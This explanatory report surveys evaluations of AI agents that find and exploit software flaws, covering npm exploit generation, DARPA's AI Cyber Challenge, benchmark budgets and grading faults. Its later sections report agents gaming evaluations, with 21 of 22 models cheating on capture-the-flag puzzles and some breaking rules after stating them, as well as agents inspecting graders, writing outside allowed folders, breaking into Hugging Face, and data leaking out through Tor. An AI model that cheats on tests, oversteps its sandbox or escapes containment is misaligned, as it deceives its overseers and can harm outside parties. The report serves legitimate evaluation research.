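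The code was only lightly disguised, however. In the paper's lodash example, the function setWith and the file it loads, \_baseSet, keep their names, so a model trained on the package might still recognise it. The result is good evidence that the system doesn't depend on the exact text of the code, but weaker evidence that it isn't recalling flaws from its training data.

A better test uses a private collection of flaws that NodeMedic-FINE, a conventional tool, had found in npm packages. None of the flaws had a CVE or a public exploit, so the model can't have memorised published exploits for them. LLMVD.js produced valid exploits for 244 of 259 packages (94%), while NodeMedic-FINE produced them for 127. These flaws may be easier to find than most, though, because a conventional tool had already detected all of them.

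### What happened on new packages

The last test came closest to a real search. The researchers collected 17,151 packages released or updated on npm in December 2025 and used text patterns to find code that might be dangerous, such as calls to JavaScript's eval function, which runs text as code. From the matches, they sampled 65 packages for each of the four flaw types.

| Packages | Number | Passed the automatic check | Accepted after human review |
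|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 517 | 490 | 433 |
| Private collection | 259 | 256 | 244 |
| New packages | 260 | 84 | 36 |

The agents flagged 112 of the 260 new packages and produced exploits that passed the automatic check for 84, but only 36 of those were genuine. That is 43%, compared with 88% on the public collections. Some drop was likely, because many of the new packages probably have no flaw of these types, and any exploit reported for a safe package is a false alarm.

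In some of the rejected exploits, the agent imitated a missing environment by replacing built-in functions with its own versions. In others, it attacked through tests, examples or internal code that a program using the package wouldn't call. The researchers say their review was strict and may have rejected some real flaws. They accepted 17 of 26 exploits for command injection but only 6 of 37 for path traversal.

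In the older collections, most of the rejected prototype pollution exploits had a different problem. In 34 of the 41, the agent passed JavaScript's shared object, or the built-in that holds it, directly to the package. An attacker can't normally supply such an object from outside.

FAST exploited two of the new packages, and the other two conventional tools exploited none. The agents exploited 36 of the 260. The researchers chose packages that contained suspicious code, and nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed, so this 14% rate doesn't show how common such flaws are in new npm packages. By the time of publication, the researchers had reported all 36 flaws to the maintainers, three of whom had acknowledged the reports.

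The model cost about 9 cents per package across all the samples, so having people separate the 36 real flaws from the 48 false alarms probably cost more than the search.

### A competition with planted flaws

Testers can plant new flaws in real software, so that they know which flaws a model should find and the model can't have seen the answers. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems had to find and patch flaws without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

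In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The scored part had 63 flaws, 40 in C projects and 23 in Java projects. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzing drivers were already available.

In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems received a set of recent code changes, which narrowed their search. The sets that contained a planted flaw ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. These 32 challenges contained 30 of the 63 flaws. To find the other 33, the systems had to search the whole project.

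To prove a flaw, a system submitted an input that caused abnormal behaviour, such as a crash. The competition therefore tested whether systems could find and confirm flaws, but didn't require them to take control of anything. Proving a flaw earned at most two points, while a working patch earned up to six.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. They had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. These figures count a flaw if any system found it, so they are higher than one system's rate would be.

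Some systems also failed for reasons unrelated to finding flaws. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which may have crashed two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in final scores to stability. Team Atlanta, whose system kept working throughout, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Several other systems stopped partway.

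### How much did the language models add?

After the final, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing without a language model on the drivers that could reach the planted flaws. Each driver got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they repeated the experiment three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

So more than half of the flaws didn't need a language model. This was partly intentional. The organisers designed the flaws in Wireshark and two other C projects to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes, and made most of them easy to trigger.

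Together, the competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Three of the teams had little more than basic fuzzing and a language model, yet each found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

The models helped most when only input in a strict format could reach the flaw. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random rarely produces a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, but a model can read the code that parses the file and write a program that builds one. The models also worked out how to get an input through compression or URL encoding. They did worse when the input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, because they made small errors at each one.

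Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that supplied recent changes, so the models were better at examining a marked piece of code than at searching a whole project. An attacker could still use this ability by monitoring a project's changes as they appear, but examining those changes is easier than finding an unknown flaw somewhere in millions of lines of code.

Planted flaws can also look artificial. Some in the final were deliberate backdoors labelled with a "flag", as in hacking puzzles. A model may recognise such code more easily than an ordinary programming mistake.

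### Real flaws in the same projects

The systems also found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, 6 in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of them. Woeste gives a count of 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed the reports to maintainers. DARPA published its count only days after the final, so later checking may explain some of the difference.

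Engineers at the security company Ada Logics reproduced all 27 flaws before anyone contacted the maintainers, but Woeste writes that some turned out not to matter. Some projects had already changed the code, and OSS-Fuzz had already reported one flaw that its project had not yet fixed. Others were outside what the project regards as a security problem. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Microsoft Office files, tells users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so it doesn't count an input that only causes an exception as a vulnerability.

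Woeste thinks some projects fixed flaws early because the teams had sent them new fuzzing drivers, which then found the same flaws. If so, ordinary fuzzing could have found those flaws once someone had written a suitable driver.

The final was cheap compared with human research. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, which includes patching but not two years of development or the prizes. DARPA's average of $152 is the cost per successful submission rather than per flaw, and a submission could be a triggering input, a patch, a judgement on an alert or a combined report.

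The teams kept searching after the final. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, during a paid follow-up that ended in March 2026, and the government awarded $830,000 for this work. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, lists 62 new flaws in 26 projects, with 43 of the flaws confirmed by maintainers and 36 patched. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and Woeste reports that 9 had fixes and maintainers had confirmed another 8.

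Maintainers had accepted roughly two thirds of each team's findings. The rest aren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have answered some of the reports yet.

### Big Sleep and the OpenSSL flaws

Google's Big Sleep agent searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, described Big Sleep's first real discovery, a flaw that made SQLite access memory just before the start of a block on the stack. Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Google judged the flaw exploitable, which it could do without having a finished exploit.

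In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws it had reported using its AI agent, Big Sleep. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* names the image software ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg among the affected projects. According to Çelebi (2025), in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and people then verify it.

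Google has also credited Big Sleep with stopping an attack. Google Cloud describes a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google identified it by combining Big Sleep with information from its threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, so the agent may have had clues about where to look. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give details, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent contributed.

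The results for the encryption library OpenSSL are easier to check. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes AISLE, a company whose system searches for flaws, as saying it discovered all twelve vulnerabilities announced in OpenSSL's 27 January 2026 release. AISLE also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given 2025 CVE numbers. All of these flaws went through OpenSSL's own disclosure process, so the maintainers had accepted them as real.

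### What a count of discoveries leaves out

AISLE found all twelve of the flaws announced in that OpenSSL release, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL contained. In DARPA's final, the organisers knew which flaws had been planted, so they could see that the seven systems together missed nine of them.

A count of confirmed flaws also leaves out false alarms. The npm researchers could truthfully have announced 36 new vulnerabilities without mentioning the 48 other exploits that passed their automatic check but were false. A system with those results is useful to a team with time to review them. It would be much less useful with 48,000 false alarms, even if it found the same 36 real flaws.

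Larger counts can be even harder to interpret. *SEC-bench Pro* mentions that Anthropic's Mythos has reported thousands of vulnerabilities, but a report may describe a suspicion, a confirmed flaw or something maintainers already know about. The total also doesn't show whether most of the reports came from a few badly written projects.

Google, AISLE and FuzzingBrain all report on their own systems. They choose which software to search and when to announce the results, and they have an interest in announcing the good ones. Flaws that nobody has fixed yet usually stay secret, so a published list may also omit some of the most serious discoveries. This selection could make a system look better or worse than it is.

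A list of discoveries also doesn't show how much the language model contributed. Zhang and colleagues could answer that for planted flaws by running a fuzzer on the same code. For a flaw in real software, somebody would have to give a conventional tool the same target, computing time and human help. A flaw that went undetected through years of fuzzing was probably hard to find with the existing drivers, but a new driver might have been enough to find it.

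### What maintainers have to deal with

Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them short of time and money, must check whether each report describes a real problem. Woeste says that low-quality reports already plague them, which is why engineers reproduced every flaw from DARPA's final before reporting it. She suggests that before reporting a finding, automated systems should check it against the project's own definition of a security flaw.

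This requires telling valid alerts from invalid ones, which the systems in the final didn't do reliably. The organisers sent them 13 alerts of the sort that code-scanning tools produce, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Among the systems that judged every alert, 42-b3yond-6ug's got 10 right and Shellphish's got 9, compared with the 8 that a system would have got right by calling every alert valid.

Maintainers and researchers may also disagree about who is responsible for a flaw. Some flaws in the private npm collection had no CVE because the packages' developers assumed that the calling program would check the input first.

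A suggested patch may save the maintainer work, but it needs careful review. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents, Claude Code and a simpler one, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws. Human experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 to be wrong. In one common error, the agent stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of iterations, without correcting the mistake that caused the loop.

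### From discovery to exploit

The evidence that agents can find and confirm unknown flaws is much stronger than the evidence that they can exploit them. The 36 accepted npm exploits triggered their marker events through the packages' public functions. But they had no memory defences to overcome, and the researchers wrote no downstream program to show that an outsider could reach the flaws. The discoveries in C code from DARPA's final went only as far as an input that triggers the flaw.

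A stronger example came out of *SEC-bench Pro* by accident. While its researchers were building and running the test, their agents found two unknown flaws in V8, and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. Google fixed one of the V8 flaws, a sandbox escape, and paid a $20,000 reward for it. Since Google had no part in the test, the payment is independent evidence that the flaw mattered, though an attacker would usually need other flaws as well to take over a browser.

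Agents in ExploitGym completed attacks through flaws other than the intended ones, but those flaws may have been public for years. The two unreported flaws Astra found are better evidence that agents can find unknown flaws, because the target was recent software. However, Astra found them during a test on known flaws, so they don't show how often it would succeed without a known flaw to start from.

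## How do budgets, retries and cheating change a score?

An agent's success rate depends partly on how many tries it gets. Zhu and colleagues' team of agents exploited 18% of web flaws in one attempt and 42% in five. Testers also affect the rate by choosing how long an attempt may last, what help the agent gets and which tasks count. Some agents also pass tasks without doing the work.

### Several attempts at the same flaw

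Zhu and colleagues use pass at 5 as their main measure because an attacker needs only one successful attempt. That measure suits an attack that someone can prepare on their own copy of the software. Against a live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate for a single attempt matters more.

Pass at k can be estimated from any number of attempts that is at least k. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

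pass at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose an agent tries to exploit a flaw five times and succeeds once. Four of the ten possible sets of three attempts leave out the successful one, so pass at 3 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

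ExploitBench shows why extra attempts are useful. Lee and Brumley ran Anthropic's four models five times on each V8 flaw but counted only three of those runs, to match the other models. If a model exploited a flaw in one of the five runs, it got full credit or none, depending on whether that run was among the three counted. The formula would have used all five runs and given it 0.6.

The success rate over five attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one attempt, p. The formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ assumes that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success. For Zhu and colleagues' team of agents, which had a single-attempt rate of 18%, the formula gives 63%, but the observed rate was 42%.

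With only 14 flaws, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in ten. More likely, some flaws were far harder than others. For example, more attempts were unlikely to reveal alf.io's hidden address. If the team had no chance on eight of the flaws and a 42% chance per attempt on each of the other six, its overall success rate would still be 18% with one attempt, but only about 40% with five.

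A larger test shows the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts each at finding and repairing flaws in 250 code repositories. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 64.2% of the time in one attempt, so the shortcut predicts 98% in four, but the actual figure was 72.8%. Astra passed 138 tasks every time and failed 68 every time, so a retry could make a difference on only 44.

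Retries can also change which agent looks better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% with one attempt, well below Astra, but 73.6% with four, slightly above Astra. On 92 tasks, its results varied between attempts.

In ExploitGym's main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, so the results can't show how much retries would help or whether a failure was bad luck.

### Out of how many?

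Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (17.5%), but some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Together, the models solved 239 tasks across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, including some longer ones. Mythos Preview's 157 are 66% of those.

The 66% is too high because the 239 tasks include all of Mythos Preview's successes but leave out every exploitable flaw that no model exploited. GPT-6 Astra later solved about 381 tasks, by OpenAI's figures. If OpenAI counted successes in the same way, at least that many of the flaws are exploitable, and Mythos Preview's true success rate on exploitable flaws is between 17.5% and 41%.

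CWE-bench doesn't have this problem, because its researchers accepted a task only if they had a patch that passed. Doing the same for ExploitGym would mean writing hundreds of difficult exploits. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in not having them, because complete solutions aren't widely available for models to memorise.

A small test also makes a score less precise. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview used 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%, to run its own code. If those flaws were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 59%.

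In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 used none of the 41 flaws to run its own code, and its interval runs from 0% to about 9%. The two intervals are far apart, so luck doesn't explain the difference between the models. But a difference of one or two flaws means very little in a test this small.

The interval covers only the luck of which flaws ended up in the sample, and doesn't correct for ExploitBench's leaning towards promising flaws.

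### Limits on time, turns and money

Every test stops an agent at some point. ExploitGym allowed two hours per task, and ExploitBench allowed 300 turns. CVE-GENIE, which reproduces flaws from CVE entries, was limited to $5 and 45 minutes.

Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because they think other limits mix up a model's ability with its provider's prices and speed. A spending limit penalises models that cost more per token, and prices in their test varied by a factor of ten. A time limit penalises models whose provider responds slowly. They point out that models in ExploitGym differed about eightfold in the number of turns they took under the same two-hour limit.

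Most of that eightfold difference arises because the model with the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped by itself after an average of 14 minutes. Dividing each model's requests by its running time gives between 2.1 and 5.4 requests per minute, so speed accounts for a difference of about 2.6 times, which is still enough to affect a score.

Delays can be much longer. On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of almost four hours (144 turns) to run any of the patched code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged less than three minutes (32 turns).

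Turns also vary in how much work they involve. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text a model produced per turn varied about threefold. An agent can use a turn to run one short command or a long script. A limit on turns therefore favours models that do more per turn, even if they are slow or expensive.

Money is probably the most important limit for someone planning many attacks. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $260 per success counting failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 cost only $3.40 per task because it stopped so early, but about $440 per success.

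Mythos Preview's ExploitBench runs cost an average of $204 each. At that rate, three runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000. That is roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited to run its own code, about a seventh of the $10,000 Google pays for such an exploit.

These costs depend on billing as well as on the model. Lee and Brumley got the same results at half the cost per run by connecting directly to the providers, which then charged less for repeated text. Under a fixed budget, the same model could have worked twice as long.

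### What happened with six hours

In ExploitGym's main experiment, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues then tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit.

Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off by the end. The longer runs raised the number of tasks solved by at least one model from 190 to 239. Nearly all of the extra 49 must have come from Mythos Preview.

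The two-hour score therefore understates what Mythos Preview can do but is about right for Opus 4.6. However, if the six-hour runs started afresh, each was also a second attempt, so some of the 49 may be due to better luck rather than more time.

Wang and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of the six-hour runs because of the cost. It had run out of time more often than Mythos Preview, so the two-hour limit may have lowered its score more.

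### Coaching and scaffolds

Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the public models much on ExploitBench, because those models often had many turns left when they got stuck. But a model that stops early also leaves turns unused, and it might get further if prompted to continue.

A second experiment tested this. The scaffold sent the model a reminder when it had gone 50 turns without asking for a grade, when it had used three quarters of its turns, or when it stopped before using them all. Lee and Brumley call this coaching, although the reminders contained no advice about the flaw. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

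| Model and condition | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Own code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
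| Claude Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built engine primitives from 13 to 22 out of 41, so its original score must have partly reflected when it stopped or requested a grade. Coaching didn't get the model past V8's heap sandbox more often, so coaching seems to help a model use abilities it already has.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8 with coaching. However, connection failures ended its coached runs early about three times as often as its uncoached runs, so the reminders may not have caused the drop. With coaching, Mythos Preview produced general primitives on six more flaws but full exploits on two fewer, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

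Running GPT-5.5 in Codex helped almost as much as coaching did, at a fifth of the original cost. Lee and Brumley credit Codex's prompts, the way it manages the model's memory, and the fact that it stops on its own. They didn't test the other models in their makers' scaffolds, so it's unknown whether those models would have gained as much.

Using one plain scaffold for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate the danger because an attacker would probably use whichever scaffold works best. ExploitGym ran most models in their makers' own tools. This is closer to real use but makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the tool's.

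### Refusals

An agent that refuses a task usually gets the same score as one that tries and fails. In Zhu and colleagues' web tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 31% of the time and exploited nothing. The open models also kept repeating approaches that didn't work, so refusals can't fully explain that result.

A refusal can come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests. AI companies can turn off the filters for approved researchers, but the trained refusals remain. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks with the filters off. At its usual success rate of 6%, those tasks would have added about two successes, so these refusals had little effect on its score. When OpenAI's filters were on, they stopped GPT-5.5 completely.

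Researchers also differ in how they count refusals. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as failed if the model's provider blocks the request. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, left out one set of runs by xAI's Grok 4.20 because the model ended 18 of 23 tasks almost immediately, 13 of them without taking any action.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent to repair its software should count them, because it needs to know whether the agent will do the job. For someone estimating what an attacker could do with an unfiltered model, a blocked request is not evidence about the model's ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has turned off developers' filters for this reason. It notes that the public doesn't get the models without those filters.

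### Memorised answers and faulty tests

A model may pass a task by repeating an exploit from its training data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by using flaws newer than the model, disguising the code or planting new flaws.

CWE-bench keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private. Each task is based on software with a publicly known flaw, but the researchers planted different flaws in it, so a model that just repeats the public patch fails. Preventing models from reusing public answers would be harder in a test of exploitation, because a published exploit for an old version still works on that version.

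When agents had one attempt, their scores on CWE-bench's public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 points. The planted flaws in both sets were presumably new to the models, so this difference isn't yet good evidence about memorisation. The comparison will be more useful once developers train models on the public tasks.

Faulty tasks can lower or raise a score. Some, like PoCGen's gitblame task, reject every exploit, and others accept wrong answers. Kouremetis and colleagues cite work in which applying a checklist of good practice to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of web vulnerabilities, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

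An agent may be able to get a high score without attempting the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to do this. They ran it on ten popular tests of AI agents, covering work such as programming and using websites. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks, and it reported 219 separate weaknesses.

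Many of the worst weaknesses arose because the test ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, or because the grader relied on results that the agent could change. One such mistake could affect every task in a test.

The researchers then had a coding agent repair the tests. The first repairs stopped nearly all of the original tricks, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four tests became substantially safer. After up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could cheat on less than 10% of the tasks in each of those four, and on none in two of them. Those four already kept the agent well separated from the grader, while the others would need a new design.

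None of the ten tests measures exploitation of software flaws, so BenchJack's results can't be applied directly to ExploitGym or ExploitBench. BenchJack also deliberately looks for weaknesses in the tests, so its results show how easily an agent could cheat but little about how often ordinary agents do.

### How often agents cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues measured how often agents cheat without being asked to. They gave 22 models internet access and 23 capture-the-flag puzzles from the Cybench collection. In each puzzle, the agent has to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it searched for published solutions or looked for the flag in the test's own files.

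Each model attempted the puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A language model checked every run for cheating, a program searched for signs it had missed, and people decided the doubtful cases.

| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Passed without cheating |
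|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Told not to cheat | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Warned of automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When no rule forbade cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same collection found cheating in 0.3–3.4% of runs. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating more broadly and also counted failed attempts to cheat.

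Whether all of this was cheating is debatable, because nearly all of it involved web searches, and the first set of instructions did not forbid searching for solutions. A real attacker would also search for them. The score is still misleading if readers take it as a measure of what the model can work out by itself, which was Rohlf's objection to the first results on known flaws.

Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles, only 2 of them without cheating. When told not to cheat, it passed 11, 9 of them legitimately. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.8's legitimate passes rose from 8 to 20. Both models could evidently solve many of the puzzles they had cheated on, so their first scores exaggerated their ability much less than the number of cheated passes suggests.

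Each model tried each puzzle only once under each set of instructions. The researchers estimate that a model's score could vary by about four puzzles by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 both improved by more than that.

The instructions not to cheat took almost no effort to add, but eight models still cheated on at least one puzzle they passed. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, but attempts to find the answer in the test's own files didn't. Seven models searched those files for the answer for the first time after the warning. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule before breaking it.

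The researchers recommend reporting legitimate passes separately, which requires checking the run records. They also recommend cutting off internet access and using unpublished tasks.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's hacking tests also tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues measured 30.4% for the same model with the mild instructions and 8.7% with the severe ones. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked, the models admitted in less than half of cases that their cheating was wrong, so asking the model is a poor way to check a result.

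*CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, found that the measured rate of cheating depends on how the task is presented, what the agent's tools permit, how the grader behaves and which scaffold the agent uses. Cheating rates on Cybench may be unusually high because its puzzles come from old competitions with published solutions, whereas many software flaws have no public exploit for an agent to find.

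Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs of ExploitBench, which tests exploitation itself. They found 19 cases in which an agent tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two in which it tried to write files outside its permitted folder. Some of these may have been innocent, such as attempts to install a program. The test's barriers blocked the attempts, and none earned credit.

### Keeping agents inside the test

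In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a test of cheating on programming tasks, cites OpenAI's statement on the incident. Agents that are good at hacking may also be able to escape the test environment, so testers need barriers that would withstand the agent's best attack, and they need someone to monitor the traffic outside those barriers.

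In a separate incident on 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had given the models internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead let their agents connect only to the model's provider. That restriction is safer and prevents agents from looking up answers, but in a test of exploitation it would leave them with fewer resources than a real attacker has.

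## Does success on websites predict success on other software?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it used attacks on websites as one of three measures of how dangerous the model's hacking abilities were. Its system card, the safety report published with a model, warns that the web test is a limited measure of risk because flaws in operating systems matter more to attackers. The web score would be more useful if it also predicted how well a model attacks libraries, browsers and kernels.

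Success on websites may predict success on other software, because an agent attacking any kind of software has to read code or documentation, guess what is wrong, run tools and learn from failed attempts. It may not, because attacking websites never involves some of the hardest parts of attacking other software, such as predicting how a program arranges its memory, compiling old software, or writing the program that calls a library.

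### CVE-Bench

The web test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), contains 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and rated critical, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, setting up the application and writing a working exploit, so every task is known to be possible.

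In CVE-Bench, the agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, and it succeeds if it achieves any one of them. The goals are to make the site unresponsive, read files from the server, create a file there, change the database, read a secret table, log in as the administrator, give an ordinary user more privileges, and make the server send a request to a forbidden address. The agent also gets a description of the flaw in the one-day setting, but not in the zero-day setting.

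Agents can pass a task by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. In a payroll program, for example, an agent called AutoGPT ignored the intended flaw and got in through an easier one in the login form.

Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all running GPT-4o. Their abstract reports a best score of 13%, or about five of the 40 flaws. According to the introduction, the agents reached that score with descriptions of the flaws and five attempts, but the results section reports 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10% and 12.5%.

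### Faults in the grading

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two CVE-Bench checks that were too easy to pass. One check searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause, which attackers use to extract data by timing the replies. An agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran. The other check looked for a visit to the forbidden address, but agents could visit it without going through the website.

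*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that the second fault was discovered because a GPT-4o agent kept passing a task that should have been too hard for it. Correcting the database check affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. Correcting the other fault affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 points. Nine tasks are only 22.5% of the test, which is less than the 32.5-point drop, so agents may have used the database shortcut on other tasks too.

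Version 2.0 also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. Version 2.1 changed one of the goals from uploading a file to running code on the server. Fan and colleagues later found that, in the WordPress tasks, the grader could record the site's starting state before WordPress had finished setting up its database, and then count WordPress's own changes as an attack.

OpenAI's scores come from version 1.0, which has the original faults. Without being given descriptions or source code, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87% on the 34 tasks that OpenAI managed to run. Nobody can tell how many of these successes would still count after the corrections. The vulnerabilities had all been public for well over a year, so the models may have seen write-ups of them in training.

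Scores on the corrected test are much lower, but they come from other models. Fan and colleagues tested four open-weight models on version 2.1. The best, Kimi-K2.5, exploited 18.3% of the flaws in a single attempt without descriptions and 26.1% with them. Their system, CyberEvolver, lets an agent revise its instructions and tools after each failure. With CyberEvolver and up to 16 attempts per flaw, Kimi-K2.5 exploited 37.5% without descriptions and 45% with them.

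### Why web skills might carry over

Some of the work in attacking a website also applies to other software. In one successful attack on CVE-Bench, AutoGPT targeted Spin, a tool for building and running web services. It first tried the wrong port and got an error. It then corrected the port, checked that the service was running, and worked out from the description how to make the service contact the forbidden server. An agent that compiles a C library or calls an npm package also needs to learn from error messages.

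New models also tend to improve at many kinds of hacking at once. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Britain's AISI found that the model solved 90.5% of its expert-level hacking tasks in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, two more than GPT-5.4, and exploited more than twice as many flaws on ExploitGym. We would expect such results if a general ability to plan and reason drives most of the progress.

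With all four models, CyberEvolver beat 16 ordinary attempts by the same model on web flaws, hacking puzzles and simulated break-ins. These results don't show that lessons from websites help on other software, because CyberEvolver starts afresh on every target. Fan and colleagues chose this design because they think each target calls for different tools and techniques, even when the type of flaw is the same.

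### Why they might not

An agent's high score on web vulnerabilities can depend heavily on a web-specific tool. One agent in the original CVE-Bench experiments was a team of web specialists that could use sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits database flaws. When the team was not given a description of the vulnerability, 68% of its successes involved reading a secret database table.

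In one of these attacks, on a billing program, sqlmap found the flaw. The supervising agent then told a specialist to write its own attack, and all 12 attempts failed. The team succeeded only when the specialist went back to sqlmap and used it to copy the database. This success on a website is weak evidence of whether the model could write an exploit for a library that has no such tool. Wang and colleagues note that earlier programs that automatically generate memory exploits often work only under strong assumptions, such as a particular kind of flaw or a memory layout fixed in advance.

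Agents tested on CVE-Bench also skip some of the work they would have to do to exploit a library. Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark's focus on particular web frameworks makes flaws easier to reproduce but the results less general. They cite research in which attempts to reproduce flaws in other software failed more than half the time, even with detailed instructions, unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system matched exactly.

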